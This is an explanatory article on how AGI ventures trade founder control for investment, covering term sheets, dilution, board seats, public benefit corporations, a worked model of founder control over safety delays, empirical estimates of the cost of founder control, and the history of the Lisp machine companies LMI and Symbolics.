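# How early AGI ventures trade control for capital and talent

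## What an AGI venture needs and what its funders ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A company or nonprofit that sets out to build it has to pay for years of research before it has anything to sell, and its funders usually want a say in how it spends their money. Most technology startups trade control for capital in this way several times. AGI ventures raise much larger sums, and many of their founders believe AGI will matter too much to leave to shareholders.

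Such a deal transfers two kinds of rights. Control rights are the powers to decide what the venture does, through votes, board seats, vetoes and the right to hire or dismiss the chief executive. Cash-flow rights are claims on the venture's profits or its sale price. An investor can hold many rights of one kind and few of the other.

### Money, compute and researchers

An AGI venture needs money, researchers and compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute is usually the largest cost. Money can only partly secure the other two. The big cloud companies that rent out compute often want a stake in the laboratories that use it. Top researchers are so scarce that rival companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to Fortune (2026), and a startup that had raised about $2 billion still lost a cofounder to one of those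 rivals.

Investors will pay for such people before there is a product. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, the AI researcher Etzioni counted twelve AI laboratories in 2026 that had nothing on general sale and had raised more than $29 billion, at a combined valuation of nearly $130 billion. About four-fifths of their founders held doctorates, and nearly all the companies had founders from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. Etzioni concluded that investors were basing valuations on the founders' CVs. First rounds have stayed on this scale. Discovery Loop, with a founding team of 43, raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million a head (EconoTimes, *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, 2026).

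The first difficulty for a funder is the long horizon. Etzioni compares these laboratories with biotech companies, where a drug that has not yet reached clinical trials has less than a one in ten chance of reaching the market, and development takes about a decade and $1 billion. Biotech investors respond with staged financing, paying in instalments that each depend on a scientific result. Most of the AI laboratories on Etzioni's list instead received one large sum at the start. This gives the founders more freedom in the early years and delays investors' judgement of their progress until the next funding round, when the money is running out. Staged financing would also be harder to write into a contract for AGI, which has no agreed endpoints like those of a drug trial.

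An AI company's costs also rise with success. A promising result is usually a reason to pay for a larger training run, and a popular product consumes compute every time someone uses it. Founders may therefore face their hardest bargaining just after good news, whereas in many software businesses a working product reduces the need for outside money. Founders who intend to hold back a dangerous system, or to share the benefits widely, are also asking investors to back a company that may one day choose to earn less.

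### How a funding round works

In a funding round, a company sells newly created shares for cash. The parties first agree on a pre-money valuation, the value of the company just before the investment. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation. Suppose the founders hold 10 million shares and the pre-money valuation is $80 million. Each share then costs $8, so investors who pay $20 million receive 2.5 million new shares, or 20% of a company now worth $100 million. At a pre-money valuation of $180 million, the same $20 million would have bought 10%. News reports often don't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a raise of $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation. The new investors' share was a sixth if that figure was post-money and a seventh if it was pre-money.

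Price is only one of the terms in a venture deal. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of US venture investors, publishes model documents that many deals start from. They are reviewed about once a year, according to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page. An older version, NVCA's *Term Sheet* (2019), sets out the usual terms.

Investors normally buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the founders' common stock lacks. The most important financial right is the liquidation preference. If the company is later sold for $50 million, the investors who paid $20 million for 20% would get $10 million from a plain 20% share. The preference lets them take back their $20 million instead, leaving $30 million for everyone else. If the company is sold for $500 million, they convert to common stock and collect $100 million. A stronger version, participating preferred stock,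 lets them take back their investment and also share in what remains. In the $50 million sale, they would get $20 million plus a fifth of the remaining $30 million, or $26 million in all.

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 venture investments, most of them from the late 1990s. Investors' claims ranked ahead of the founders' in all but one. In 79% of the deals, investors could also demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. Investors seldom use this right, according to the notes in the NVCA form, but it gives them some leverage. A venture that expects to need ten years could face such a demand well before it is ready.

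Other terms restrict what the company may do. Under the NVCA form, holders of preferred stock can veto a merger or sale, a change to the charter, any new class of shares that ranks equal to or above theirs, and borrowing above an agreed limit. The investors' own director must also approve certain decisions: hiring or firing executives, changing the main business, selling or licensing important technology, and entering any strategic relationship in which more than $100,000 of assets change hands. An AGI laboratory that accepted these terms unchanged would need that director's approval for almost any compute partnership. An optional "drag-along" clause obliges founders to vote for a sale of the company once the board or an agreed share of the investors has approved it.

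Since investors are paying largely for people, they also try to keep them. In 41% of the deals Kaplan and Stromberg studied, founders' shares vested over time, so a founder who left early forfeited some of them. About 70% of the deals had non-compete clauses. California prohibits most non-competes, so investors there rely mainly on vesting to keep founders.

### Dilution

Each new issue of shares dilutes the existing owners, meaning their percentage of the company falls even though they sell nothing. The table continues the example above, with investors buying 20% of the company in every round.

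| Round | New shares (millions) | All shares (millions) | First owners' percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 12.50 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.13 | 15.63 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.91 | 19.53 | 51.2% |
| 4 | 4.88 | 24.41 | 41.0% |

The first owners hold the same 10 million shares throughout. Each round multiplies their percentage by 0.8, so three rounds leave them with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, and the fourth takes them below half, to about 41%. Their shares may well be worth more than before the first round if the company's value has grown.

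Selling 20% in each round is now somewhat high for software companies. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives medians of 18% in the first ("seed") round, 18% in the next (Series A), 12% in Series B, just under 10% in Series C and 8% in Series D. Selling these percentages in turn would leave the first owners with about 59% after three rounds, 53% after four and 49% after five. These figures are rough, because each median comes from a different set of companies and because share grants to staff also dilute the founders.

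AI laboratories raise money at even higher valuations. In early 2026, the median Series A valuation was about $300 million for startups building foundation models and $55 million for companies outside AI, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. At a higher valuation, a company gives up less ownership for each dollar it raises, but a laboratory that needs a billion dollars can lose that advantage in one round.

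### Votes and board seats

If every share carries one vote, the first owners in the example keep a majority through three rounds and lose it in the fourth. Contracts can give them more or less control than their shares alone would. If their shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, their 41% of the company gives them 87% of the votes. If they hold 51.2% of the shares but investors have the vetoes above, they cannot sell the company or raise money on senior terms without the investors' permission.

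The board matters more than the shareholders' vote for most decisions, because it hires and fires the chief executive. The NVCA sample board has one seat for the lead investor, one for the other investors, one for the founders, one for the chief executive, and at least one for an outsider acceptable to both sides. If a founder is chief executive and there is only one outsider, the founders and investors have two seats each and the outsider breaks ties. But the chief executive's seat goes with the job, so if the outsider sides with the investors and they replace the founder, the founders' side drops to one seat in five.

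In the deals Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors held roughly half of the cash-flow rights and founders about 30%, yet investors had a board majority in only 25% of cases and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority. Investors typically gained full control when a company did badly. When it did very well, they kept their financial claim but gave up most of their powers. In one contract, the founder lost voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure. Under such a clause, the founder of a laboratory that plans to have no earnings for years could lose control even if its research was on schedule.

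Investors gain control of startup boards over time. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) followed 7,780 US startups from 2002 to 2017. Founders and executives controlled 47% of boards at the first financing, and investors controlled 62% by the fourth. Dilution explained part of this shift, but the shift persisted after Ewens and Malenko accounted for changes in ownership. They also note that a veto holder can block a sale or a share issue but needs a board majority to start one.

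How much control investors get depends heavily on bargaining power. After the second financing round, investors controlled 60% of the boards of startups first financed in 2003, but about 25% for those first financed in 2013, when capital was more plentiful. Rented cloud computing, which arrived in 2006, also made investor control less likely in the industries where it did the most to cut early hardware costs. AGI ventures, by contrast, face high hardware costs, which weaken their bargaining position. Whether investor demand offsets this depends on when the venture has to raise money.

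### Founder control and mission commitment

Founder control means that the founders can overrule investors. Mission commitment is a legal or informal promise to put a stated public purpose ahead of profit in some decisions. A laboratory can have one without the other, as two hypothetical examples show, though founders tend to speak of them together.

At the first venture, the founder holds 60% of the votes and picks the board. She has publicly promised that outside testers will examine every model before release. Four years later, a rival is about to release first, and she drops the promise. No investor can outvote her, and nobody else has standing to object.

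The founders of the second laboratory hold 15% of the votes. Its charter contains the same testing rule, and only a panel of trustees who own no shares can change it. The panel also elects most of the board. The founders try to skip the tests, and the trustees refuse. When the founders try again, the board dismisses them, and the mission they wrote stays in place.

A founder who bargains for extra votes therefore gains protection only from investors. That may be enough while the founder still holds to the purpose, so mistaking founder control for protection of the purpose does little harm in the early years. A commitment meant to outlast a change of mind needs someone other than the founders who can see a breach and has the power to act on it. But such trustees can misjudge, know too little about the technology, or defend a rule after it has stopped making sense.

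### What different funders want

| Funder | Main aim | Usual requests | Main danger for the venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patron | Progress on the mission itself | Influence over direction; few financial rights | One person's change of mind ends the funding |
| Venture capitalist | A large gain from a sale or stock market listing | Preferred stock, board seats, vetoes | Pressure to sell or launch early |
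| Strategic investor | Technology, customers or supply contracts | Exclusivity, access to research, shared revenue | Dependence on a supplier that may also compete |
| Acquiring company | The team and its technology outright | All the shares and votes | Promises last only as long as the buyer honours them |
| Government | National capability and security | Local presence, access, limits on foreign owners | Policy changes with the politics |

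Real rounds mix these kinds of investor. Etzioni found ten to twenty investors in each, including venture firms, corporations, state funds and rich individuals, and the chip maker Nvidia had a stake in nine of the twelve laboratories. Early-stage venture investors aim for about ten times their money. Most of the twelve will probably return nothing, so Etzioni estimates that one winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to make up for the others. Investors who reason this way have little use for a modest success.

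Strategic investors can gain influence with few votes or none. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission, examined three such partnerships. According to press reports that the staff cite, the shares in two of the three carried no votes. The cloud companies still obtained, to varying degrees, a share of revenue, consultation and exclusivity rights, and access to the developers' technology and financial information. Each developer had to spend a large part of the investment on its investor's cloud, which lowers the investor's risk and leaves the developer less free to choose its next supplier.

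A government can affect control without investing. In the United States, a federal committee reviews foreign investments for security risks. The NVCA form has a clause for deals that close in stages before the committee has cleared them. Under that clause, the foreign investor gets no control, board seat or access to unpublished technical information until the committee clears the deal.

### Legal forms

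A nonprofit cannot sell ownership, so nobody can buy shares to dilute or outvote its board. It also cannot pay out profits. It relies on donations, grants, loans and contracts, and few donors can pay for as much compute as a large company can.

An ordinary corporation can sell shares, and its directors work for the shareholders. In Delaware, where many US startups incorporate, directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits the shareholders financially. When directors sell control of the company, they must run a process reasonably designed to get the best available price.

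A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Delaware has allowed this form since 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen such companies that now trade on stock markets or plan to. The benefit can be very broad. One AI company's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...", and some investors may discount its stock for that reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

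A July 2026 Delaware ruling on a student lender clarified how much the public benefit corporation form protects. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the lender was short of cash and agreed to borrow $28 million from two funds that already held about a quarter of its common stock. In return, the funds could name a majority of the board and veto mergers, share issues and changes of management. Other shareholders sued. The court dismissed the claim, holding that the best-price rule cannot bind directors who are legally required to weigh other interests too. An AGI venture's board could use the same freedom to turn down a high bidder who would abandon the mission, but here the ruling protected directors who had given creditors control.

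Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its shareholders. Since 2020, Delaware has not required a supermajority vote for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. In the dilution example, with one vote per share and no special clause in the charter, the investors who hold 59% after the fourth round could vote to drop the public benefit.

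## Estimating what control costs

A term sheet sets one price for a package of shares and rights, so it doesn't show what it would cost a founder to keep a particular power. One way to estimate that cost is to calculate how much cash investors would lose if the founder had the final say on a given decision. Another is to compare the valuations of companies whose founders kept control with those of companies whose founders gave it up.

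### Decisions the contract cannot foresee

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not cover every situation that may arise. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a biotech company looking for a cure for diabetes when new research suggests a different approach. Nobody could have written the right response into the original deal, but the parties could have agreed who would choose it. An AGI laboratory faces the same problem when it must decide whether to release a system whose abilities nobody could have described when the investors signed.

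Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, asked who should control such decisions. Their model pairs a founder who has no money with a wealthy investor who cares only about cash. The founder also cares about "private benefits", which the investor cannot share. Hart's examples include personal satisfaction, a better reputation, jobs for incompetent friends, and money diverted to the founder's other companies. A founder's attachment to a mission is also a private benefit in this model, and an investor may find it hard to tell a sincere mission from a wish to stay in charge.

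Hart illustrates the conflict with a project that is losing money. The founder gets 10% of the cash and the investor gets 90%, but the founder also values carrying on at $100. If closing the project saves $200, they are better off overall closing it, but the founder would get only $20 and so carries on. If closing saves only $80, they are better off overall continuing, but the investor would get $72 and so closes it. Giving either of them control in both cases therefore leads to the wrong decision in one.

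### A worked example

Suppose an AGI project needs 70 units of money. Once the system is built, someone must decide whether to launch it immediately or delay for safety work. The mission value in the table is how much the founder values the delay, in the same units.

| Decision | Cash | Mission value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Launch | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The investor takes all the cash, and the founder has no money of her own. Delay is the better choice overall, by 10.

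If the founder has control, she delays the launch. The investor would then get back only 60 of the 70 invested, and so refuses to fund the project. A side payment does not help, because the investor would pay at most the 40 gained from a launch and the founder would want at least 50 to allow it.

If the investor has control, the project gets its money and the investor launches. The founder values a delay at 50 and would pay 40 for it, but she has no money and cannot transfer mission value to the investor. Hart identifies this lack of wealth as the main obstacle to bargaining after the event. Even a share of the cash would not be enough. Suppose she had negotiated 30% of it, leaving the investor with 70 from a launch. If she gave up her whole share for a delay, the investor would still get only 60.

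The contract can also let events decide who has control. Let *p* be the probability that the decision falls to the founder. The investor breaks even if

60*p* + 100(1 − *p*) ≥ 70,

which simplifies to 100 − 40*p* ≥ 70, so *p* can be at most 0.75. Each ten percentage points of control costs the investor 4 in expected cash and gives the founder 5 in expected mission value. She can have up to 75 points because a launch earns 30 more than the project costs. A more expensive project leaves less room: the limit falls to 50% if the project needs 80 and to 25% if it needs 90. If it needs 60 or less, she can keep control in every case.

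Funding depends on how often the investor expects the founder to get to decide. A clause that lets her delay "whenever safety requires it" will deter an investor who thinks she would use it more than three-quarters of the time.

So far, the arrangement would work just as well with a coin weighted three to one as with a real event. It works better if the event identifies the cases in which delay matters most. Suppose that outside testers find a dangerous ability in half of all cases. Delay has a mission value of 90 in those cases and 10 in the rest, so the average is still 50. The contract gives the decision to the founder if the testers find something and to the investor otherwise. The investor expects (60 + 100)/2 = 80, which more than covers the cost. Total value averages (150 + 100)/2 = 125, compared with 110 if the founder always delays and 100 if the investor always launches.

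The central idea of the model, as Hart summarises it, is that the founder should have control in the events where pursuing cash would destroy the most value, and the investor should have control in the rest. The dividing line is set so that the investor breaks even. A later comment with the same title, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the original result on contingent control holds only under an additional condition.

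If the founder has control throughout, the investor can pay her to launch when the tests find nothing, but may not recover the investment. She would accept anything above 10, but the launch is worth an extra 40 to the investor. If she holds out for all of it, the investor ends up with 60 in both cases and would not have put in 70. *Financial Contracting*, Goldstein's lecture notes on the model, makes the general point that bargaining can lead to the right decision and still leave the investor with less than the investment.

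Goldstein also notes that the parties need an event that a court can verify, or at least a verifiable signal closely tied to it. Earnings are easier to verify than danger. If either the founder or the investor chooses the people who test for danger, the other has to allow for findings that favor the side that chose them.

A patron who values the mission at a fifth of its worth to the founder values a delay at 60 + 10 = 70, and so can fund founder control outright. But if the same patron had control, it would launch, because launching is worth 100. It would delay only if it valued the mission at four-fifths or more of its worth to the founder. A founder with a sympathetic backer may therefore still need to keep control of the decision.

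### How venture contracts divide control

Real contracts make control depend on events. Kaplan and Stromberg found that voting control could change hands in 18% of the deals they studied, and in 25% of first rounds, depending on how the company performed and whether the founders' shares vested. Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of deals if the founders met every condition and in 69% if they met none. Founders had a majority in 24% and 12% of deals, respectively.

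In 95% of the deals, investors' preferred stock automatically turned into common stock if the company listed on a stock market on good enough terms, which ended their special powers. The typical contract required a listing price three times what they had paid, which is a return of about 31% a year over four years.

The triggers tended to be things outsiders could check. Financial results affected some right or payment in 17% of deals, and non-financial results in 9%. Hart mentions drug approvals and patent grants as examples. A safety test could in principle also serve as a trigger if both sides trusted whoever ran it.

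Hart points out that the theory does not require investors to take over when a company does badly. Some founders are the wrong people to run a company once it has succeeded and needs professional management, so the model implies that investors should take control of those companies in good times. Hart suggests that contracts avoid this because founders would work less hard, or even make good results look bad, if success meant being replaced. Keeping control after success partly suits a mission-minded founder, since the decision about releasing a powerful system comes after technical success. But the standard contract returns control to the founder when the company goes public, and a laboratory may have to make that decision while it is still raising private money.

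Hart also expects investors to hold less control in late rounds, when a company needs little additional cash relative to its prospects. The published figures do not show this for boards, where investors had a majority in 12% of first rounds and 25% of all rounds.

Kaplan and Stromberg obtained their contracts from fourteen venture firms they had a relationship with, so the sample is not random. They also did not measure how much more an investor would have paid for a company with weaker founder rights, which requires looking at valuations.

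### Rich or king

*The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give up more of the company to attract cofounders, staff and investors tend to build a more valuable company, but someone else often ends up running it.

Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five board seats in return for two large rounds of funding. When the company needed a third round, the board replaced him as chief executive. His successor sold Wily for $375 million in 2006, and Cirne admitted he could never have achieved this himself. He still funded his next company himself for as long as he could, and made sure to keep control of the board and stay chief executive.

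Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested the idea on 6,130 American startups in technology and life sciences, using a yearly survey of chief executives and finance chiefs from 2005 to 2012. Each year, 10 to 20% of those invited replied, and in return they received detailed figures on executive pay at similar companies. The median company was about six years old, had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of the companies, and founders and other insiders held most of the board seats in 21%.

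Wasserman scored founder control from zero to two, with one point if a founder was chief executive and one if insiders had a board majority. He measured value by the pre-money valuation at the latest funding round. His main estimates held constant the company's age, its executives' experience and pay, the type of investor in the latest round and the size of the board.

Wasserman's estimates imply that each point of control reduced the valuation by 14.6 to 18.0%, less than the 17.1 to 22.0% printed in the paper. The estimates are drops of 0.158 and 0.199 in the natural logarithm of the valuation. A drop of 0.158 multiplies the valuation by e^(−0.158) = 0.854, which makes it 14.6% lower. When converting the logarithms to percentages, Wasserman instead calculated the gain from giving up a point of control, which is 17.1% for the smaller estimate, since 1/0.854 = 1.171.

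If the effect compounds, a company whose founder both holds the top job and controls the board is worth 27 to 33% less (0.854² = 0.73 and 0.820² = 0.67). Treating the printed percentages as reductions would overstate the loss at 31 to 39%. The next table applies the corrected figures to a company that would be worth $100 million without founder control and wants to raise $20 million.

| Founder's side controls | Pre-money valuation | Share sold for $20 million |
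|---|---|---|
| Neither the top job nor the board | $100 million | 16.7% |
| One of them | $82–85 million | 19.0–19.6% |
| Both | $67–73 million | 21.5–22.9% |

On these figures, existing owners who keep full control give up an extra 5 to 6% of the company in this round, and the shares they keep are worth less. Companies with more founder control had also raised less money. Converted in the same way, Wasserman's estimates imply 26 to 34% less capital for each point of control. For a laboratory that must buy compute to make progress, raising less capital could matter more than the lower valuation.

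### Does control cause the lower valuation?

Founders might be more likely to stay in charge of companies that are already weak. Wasserman partly addressed this problem by comparing companies with themselves over time. About half had answered the survey more than once, and the lower estimate, 14.6%, comes from changes within those companies. Lasting differences between companies, such as a better original idea, cannot explain this estimate. Wasserman also adjusted for the founders' experience, the industry, the location and the state of the economy when each company began, and found similar effects.

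These checks do not establish which way the effect runs. If a company wins a major customer between two surveys, its value may rise and then attract investors who take board seats. A failing company may be unable to recruit a new chief executive, so the founder keeps the job. Both patterns would appear in the data as a cost of control. Wasserman acknowledges in a note that an investor's confidence in a company may help the founder attract resources, and that the tests do not assume causality in either direction. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 22% for each point of control, without accounting for reverse causation.

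Wasserman found no statistically significant effect in companies up to two years old, but a clear one from the third year on. The proposed reason is that a technical founder is often the best person to build the first product but a poor choice to run sales and management afterward. Founders may therefore be able to keep control at little cost at the start, though the test could have missed a small effect in young companies.

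The need for capital made less difference than Wasserman expected. The effect was about as large in software and digital media as in drugs, clean technology and hardware. Venture capital was associated with higher valuations and less founder control, and angel investment with lower valuations and more control. Founders who had started a company before, or who recruited executives through their own contacts, seemed to avoid the trade-off, with both more control and higher valuations.

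### Accepting less money from a better investor

A direct test would offer the same company to several investors at once. In *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, Hsu (2004) came close by surveying startups connected with an entrepreneurship course at MIT. Of these, 51 had received more than one offer for their first professional funding round, for a total of 148 offers. Hsu compared the offers each company received, so differences between companies could not affect the result.

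Only 43% of the companies took the offer with the highest valuation. Investors with more experience in the startup's industry paid 10 to 14% less for the same shares, and the odds that a founder accepted their offers were about three times as high. In one case described by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, a software company chose an offer at a $12.5 million valuation from a fund with 33 earlier deals in the field over the highest bid, which came from an investor with nine.

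When Hsu compared accepted offers across companies, experienced investors appeared to pay more, presumably because they were backing better companies. Among offers to the same company, experienced investors offered less. This is a good reason to be wary of any estimate that cannot compare offers to the same company.

Hsu's discount is a price for reputation, contacts and advice. It should not be read as a price for control, because few founders shared their term sheets and Hsu could not compare the other terms. A well-regarded investor might have asked for fewer vetoes, or for more. Most of the offers also date from 1998 to 2000, when plentiful money let founders choose between investors. Still, the study shows that founders will give up a good part of the price for something else they value, which can include control.

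### Companies listed with unequal votes

The success of listed companies whose founders hold extra votes seems to contradict Wasserman. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counts 961 companies with unequal votes among 9,343 US listings from 1980 to 2025, or about 10%. The share rose to 41% in 2025, when 15 of the 31 technology listings had unequal votes. Anthropic went further in 2026 by giving 50.1% of the votes to a single share held by its founders' company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

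Ritter also tracked what investors earned over the three years after listing, compared with similar companies that had been on the market for longer.

| Type of company | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, unequal votes | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, equal votes | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, unequal votes | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, equal votes | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

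These returns start from the closing price on the first day of trading, when buyers already know how the votes are divided. If unequal votes reduce a company's value from $10 billion to $8 billion, buyers pay $8 billion. If the company then grows by a fifth, they earn 20%, the same return they would have earned from equal growth at the higher price with equal votes. The founders and early investors bear the $2 billion loss, which the table does not show.

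Data on listed companies also leave out the companies that never reached the stock market. Suppose 100 founders insist on control and five of their companies go public, while 100 others give up control and fifteen of theirs do. The five may well be excellent, perhaps because only an exceptional company could raise enough money on those terms. But their returns do not reflect the outcomes of the 95 that failed, stayed small or were sold early, and a founder about to raise a first round does not yet know whether her company would be among the five or the 95.

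Founders who keep control when their companies go public also differ from other founders in other ways. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) links founder control at listing to changes in the availability of financing, and finds it more often in younger companies with more valuable patents. A founder with a strong technology and several willing funders can ask for more votes, and the same strengths would help the share price later. Ritter's figures show that public investors have done well from some founder-controlled technology companies, but they are poor evidence that the founders gave up little to get control.

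### Using the estimates for an AGI venture

The median company in Wasserman's sample had raised $7 million in total. The twelve laboratories on Etzioni's list had raised an average of about $2.4 billion each, more than 300 times as much. The discount was similar across industries, which is some reason to expect one in AGI as well, but data from companies that raised so much less can't establish its size.

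The need for capital probably hurts an AGI founder more than those industry comparisons suggest. In 2008, Wasserman advised founders who want to stay in charge to choose a business that needs little money, and AGI needs a lot. In the worked example, raising the project's cost from 70 to 90 reduced the founder's maximum chance of control from 75% to 25%. Hart's argument that founders can recover control late in a project depends on the remaining need for cash shrinking, but an AGI laboratory's costs tend to rise with success.

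Founders of an AGI laboratory may lose less value by staying on as chief executive than founders did in Wasserman's companies. Much of the discount in those companies plausibly reflects technical founders who stayed in the job after the main work had turned to selling. An AGI laboratory remains a research organisation for longer, and investors who base their valuations on the founders' CVs would not want to lose those founders. This argument applies less well to keeping a board majority, because investors want one as protection against bad decisions of every kind.

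A power to delay for safety needs its own estimate, because Wasserman's figures come from ordinary companies, where investors worry that a founder will manage badly or refuse help. The figures do not cover a capable founder who deliberately turns down revenue. The method of the worked example is more useful for that risk, since it multiplies the cash lost through a delay by the chance of a delay. Full founder control cost the investor 40 in that example, because the founder always delayed. If the founder could delay only after a failed outside test, and both sides expected a failure in one case out of four, that right would cost the investor 10. The investor's expected cash would then be 90, well above the 70 needed. Founders who can say exactly which decision they care about may be able to keep control of it for much less than general control would cost.

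The inputs to such a calculation are guesses, and the two sides will disagree about them. A founder can test them by asking each investor for one price with the clause and one without, with all other terms the same. The difference is that investor's price for the clause. This method avoids comparing unlike companies, a problem that makes the published estimates hard to interpret.

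## Funding the research without selling control

A founder who thinks every investor demands too much control can instead seek money from customers, a personal fortune, donors, research contracts or the public sale of digital tokens. AGI projects have tried most of these. An older case from the computer industry is a useful starting point because two groups from the same laboratory financed the same design in opposite ways.

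### Two companies from one laboratory

In the 1970s, Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and others at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a computer designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By 1979 the laboratory had made about 30 of these machines, and outsiders wanted to buy more. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics grew out of this demand. Both companies sold computers for AI research, but neither was trying to build AGI.

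Greenblatt wanted customers to finance the company. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* that quite a few were willing to pay about $80,000 in advance for a machine. The engineers could reinvest that money and stay in charge. Russell Noftsker, a former administrator of the laboratory, preferred venture capital, which would bring in far more money but give investors a large say. Their talks broke down in February 1979.

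They also disagreed about who should run the company. Weinreb, a Symbolics cofounder, writes in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that Greenblatt meant to be chief executive and the rest of the team doubted he could do the job. According to an account on Knowledge (XXG), apparently a copy of Noftsker's own Wikipedia user page, Greenblatt could have had the same share of Symbolics as its other senior engineers. If so, he turned down an equal share in a company he would not have controlled.

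Most of the team sided with Noftsker. Weinreb lists 20 founders of Symbolics, of whom only five came directly from the laboratory, one of them half-time. Several others came from elsewhere at MIT or had left the laboratory earlier. Histories often say instead that 14 people left the laboratory for Symbolics. Richard Stallman, who later started the free software movement, stayed at MIT and helped LMI by writing his own versions of Symbolics's new features.

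LMI began with $10,000 from Greenblatt and about $100,000 from the father of Stephen Wyle, its first chief executive. Greenblatt remembered making about 35 of the original machines and having positive cash flow for a time. If each machine sold for $80,000 and cost $50,000 to build, selling 35 would leave about $1 million to pay the staff and design a successor.

Symbolics started with $250,000 from friends and family and soon raised $1.5 million from venture capitalists. By the late 1980s it had taken more than $70 million in venture funding. Its successor machine was late, and at one point an employee had to lend the company cash, but Symbolics later built between 1,000 and 2,000 of the machines and listed on the stock market in November 1984. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports fiscal 1986 sales of $101.6 million from products and $12.6 million from services. Symbolics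 had 58% of the Lisp machine market that year, and LMI had 13%.

### How both groups of founders lost control

By 1983 LMI needed capital too. Texas Instruments, which had already bought some of LMI's machines, took a quarter of the company. LMI licensed its technology to Texas Instruments, and Greenblatt went there several times to explain it. Texas Instruments then brought out a competing machine. Venture funds later invested in LMI, bringing the total investment to about $40 million, and brought in two presidents in succession.

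Greenblatt wanted LMI to buy its hardware from others and concentrate on software. The new managers instead ran a large factory in Andover, Massachusetts. He was still chief technical officer and a director but could not stop them. In 1986, while LMI was trying to raise another funding round, the group behind its most promising software product left to start their own company. One of the main investors had been interested mostly in that product, and the round collapsed. LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987.

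Investors in Symbolics thought Noftsker spent too much. He gave up the chief executive's job in 1984 but came back when his replacement did badly. In January 1988, the board forced him out for good, along with the company's president, for quarrelling over strategy. Total revenue fell from about $114 million in fiscal 1986 to about $81 million in fiscal 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

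Greenblatt's plan therefore gave him about three years of control. By the time he sold shares, Symbolics was already ahead, and one of his investors soon became a rival. Starting with more money might have helped LMI keep up, but it would not have saved the market for Lisp machines. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun were cheaper and could soon run Lisp well enough for most users. The US defence research agency, which had paid for many of the machines, also cut its AI spending.

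Investor control also hurt Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues found that its investors forced it to delay or cut work on a cheaper chip and to drop a project for running Lisp on Intel processors, either of which might have helped it compete with the workstations. The researchers also blame the founders, who spent lavishly and had no proper financial controls, so the cuts came during a crisis.

Two other companies sold Lisp software for ordinary computers. Lucid took $15 million from eight venture firms, never had annual revenue above about $5 million, and eventually sold its technology in pieces. Franz, a small private company, outlived it in the same market. A small team without investors expecting a large return can survive on modest sales for a long time, though survival alone isn't enough for an AGI project.

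Customers can also gain considerable power over a company without owning shares. Applied Expert Systems, an AI company of the same period, took no venture capital and built financial planning software mainly for the insurer Travelers. When tax changes led Travelers to leave financial planning, the company's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million almost at once.

### Paying from the founder's fortune

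Jeff Hawkins made his money from the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer. He cofounded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex, the outer layer of the human brain, produces intelligence, as the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins* recounts. He theorizes that the neocortex consists of thousands of small units that each learn their own model of the world. Hawkins and other private backers paid for about two decades of this research, but no reliable public figure exists for the total.

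This kind of money suits research with no product in sight, since nobody can demand it back. Numenta eventually looked for commercial work, including making other people's neural networks cheaper to run on ordinary processors. Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* reported in June 2024 that the foundation was funding Numenta's brain research, and that Hawkins hoped the money would draw researchers away from large language models.

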